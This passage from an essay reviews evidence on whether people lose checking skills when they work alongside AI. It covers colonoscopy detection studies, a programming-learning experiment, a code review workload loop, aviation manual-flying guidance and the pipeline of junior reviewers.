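The paper bases its argument on earlier studies of operators and doesn't test it. Part of the argument applies poorly to testing staff, because a code reviewer who meets an unfamiliar bug can spend an hour reading about it, whereas Uber's test-car operators had seconds to take over. The claim that unused skills fade is more relevant to checking, and researchers have recently tried to measure that loss in medicine.

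### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years'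 experience.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a large fall in their detection.

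The study was observational, and other things changed when the centres introduced AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study's count left out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than that count did. But the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they search for growths, so they can't show whether doctors hurried.

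The last row of the table also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. The figures would look much like this if extra work or a different mix of patients had lowered detection everywhere and the AI had made up part of the loss, or if doctors had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, and suggest that some trials have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

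Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. This seems more likely. A doctor used to an AI marking growths may search less carefully when it is off, without having lost the ability to search. If so, a hospital could correct the problem much faster than if the doctors had to relearn the skill.

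### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

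| Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the less experienced doctors had about 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it. For them, the 95% interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

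The Polish and Norwegian studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. That would be reassuring about doctors' underlying ability, but staff at a company that keeps its tool running would never have a period without AI in which to recover.

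A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), is a closer match to the Polish one because doctors used AI in half of the examination rooms and worked without it in the rest. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved more without AI.

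Three studies with different designs and measures can't settle whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, but the two later ones make a large, lasting loss less likely. None tested whether doctors became worse at finding the growths that AI misses, which is the skill a hospital needs from someone who checks the AI's work.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Never having learned a skill is a different problem from losing one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the first problem with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

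The programmers with AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They were not significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, they all finished both programs, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior.

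The researchers also watched recordings of the people who used AI, and sorted them by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
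| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned far more than those who only wanted working code, and took only a few minutes longer than the fastest group. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, and might have scored well however they used the AI. A company that required its staff to ask for explanations might therefore see a smaller benefit.

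People used the library for at most 35 minutes and took the quiz immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what they would know after months of using it. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which do the work with fewer questions from the user.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger but observational study, suggests that the harm depends on the learner. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of elite contests. The study attributes this exception to the qualifying process, which it says screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. If so, an employer could use a test without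 AI to find out which of its programmers are learning.

Such a test would need supervision. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%.

### A proposed loop in code review

Code reviewers may also lose skill because they are too busy. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, from July 2026, proposes that this loss could reinforce itself. AI produces more code, so reviewers read each change less carefully and learn less about finding bugs and about how their own program works, which makes their later reviews worse. They also spend less time writing code, and many practitioners think a person has to know how to build something before they can review it.

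This theory is built from practitioners' articles and Reddit threads. Language models labelled the passages, and the researchers assembled the causal links by hand. The paper describes the theory as proposed, not validated, and warns that the people writing in such sources include many early adopters and people selling tools. Some of the theory's links work in the opposite direction. For example, AI assistance may make reviewers more capable, and people who distrust AI code read it more closely.

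The theory gives no estimate of how strong any link is, and this determines how much the loop matters. Suppose a 10% loss of skill makes reviews so much shallower that reviewers lose another 5%, and that each further loss is half the one before. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20%

which is serious but stops there. If each loss caused another just as large, skill would keep falling. Someone could measure this by giving reviewers the same kind of planted bugs every few months, without AI, and comparing teams with different workloads.

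The paper cites some evidence for the first step. In a study by Yu and colleagues, individual reviewers approved more of AI agents' changes and commented on fewer over time. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved.

### How aviation keeps pilots in practice

Aviation regulators have treated fading skill as a training problem for more than a decade. In January 2013 the FAA recommended that professional pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, according to NBAA (2013), a business aviation association. A second FAA alert in 2017 urged airlines to encourage manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, with crews judging when it was safe, according to Werfelman (2017). The FAA also wanted airlines to reinforce this in pilots' proficiency checks.

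The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller guidance on manual flying, managing automation and monitoring the aircraft. A passage that a pilot quotes on a web forum (bLizZuE, in *AC 120-123*) encourages crews to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. Europe's regulator, EASA, also tries to balance using automation with keeping manual skills, but its recommendations are not mandatory.

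Pilots lose mental skills as well as manual ones. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, cites a NASA study which found that skills such as navigation and recognising failures fade quickly without practice. Recognising failures is most of what testing staff do, so they may need practice at least as much as pilots.

The guidance shows what regulators think pilots need, but not whether following it has kept pilots skilled. Finding out would require comparing pilots at airlines that followed the advice with those at airlines that didn't.

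A software company could apply the idea by picking one change in ten at random and having a reviewer list its problems before seeing the AI's review. The reviewer would get unaided practice, then some immediate feedback from the AI's list. The company could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many problems the reviewer and the AI each miss, as Boeing could have done with a second team of inspectors. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviews without AI took no longer than reviews with it, so the practice might add little time.

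### Where future reviewers come from

Companies usually get senior reviewers by hiring juniors and letting them gain experience. Modestino and Cheng found that vacancies for junior developers have fallen relative to senior ones, and US tester jobs fell 7% in 2025. Together, these findings suggest that fewer people are starting to gain that experience.

An invented example shows how long the effect takes to appear. A company has 20 senior reviewers, and two leave each year. Juniors need five years to become senior reviewers and half of them leave first, so the company has to hire four juniors a year to replace the two seniors. If it hires none for three years, it will have no shortage for the first five years, because juniors hired before the freeze are still being promoted. In the sixth, seventh and eighth years no junior is ready for promotion, and the number of senior reviewers falls from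 20 to 14. By then the company will have been hiring juniors again for several years, and its managers may not connect the shortage with the freeze. It could recruit seniors from other companies, unless they had stopped hiring juniors too.

Juniors also learn from having their work reviewed. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions* say that discussions with senior engineers shape how juniors approach later changes, and that AI reviewers rarely pass on this kind of knowledge. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects, and that mentors now matter more. A company that replaces senior reviewers with AI may therefore train its juniors less well, even if it hires as many as before.

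It is much harder to find out whether companies are teaching their remaining staff to check AI's work. Surveys count job cuts and vacancies, but none seems to count the companies that ask reviewers to practise without AI or teach them which bugs their tools miss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in research. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use their existing skills. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper says nobody can tell whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

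### Are some skills no longer worth keeping?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say they think doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other tasks, such as examining hard-to-see parts of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation", and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

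The argument is strong when a tool is good and nearly always available. Suppose AI raises a hospital's detection rate from 28% to 32%, but doctors' unaided rate falls to 22%. If the AI works in a share *a* of colonoscopies, the hospital breaks even when

32*a* + 22(1 − *a*) = 28

which gives *a* = 0.6. A hospital whose AI works 99% of the time would be much better off, even though its doctors had become worse without it.

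But this calculation counts the doctors' skill only when the AI is off. Testing staff also need their skill when the tool is working, because their job is to find what it misses. In the earlier example, a tool that finds 70% of 1,000 defects leaves 300, and careful people miss 90 of those. If they lose skill and their miss rate doubles to 60%, they miss 180, even though the tool never stopped working.

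Some skills are probably no longer necessary. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering a library's syntax to matter less, while finding errors and understanding code still matter for supervising AI. But people may learn those skills by writing code. The programmers in the experiment who wrote their own code learned more about errors by making them. However, the two people who had AI write the code and then questioned it closely got the highest scores, so writing code may not be the only way to learn to review it.

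Reviewing code without help takes years to learn, mostly from people who can already do it. A company that loses all of those people will have trouble training anyone to replace them, so wrongly deciding that it no longer needs the skill is a more serious mistake than it would be for a skill that staff could relearn in a week.
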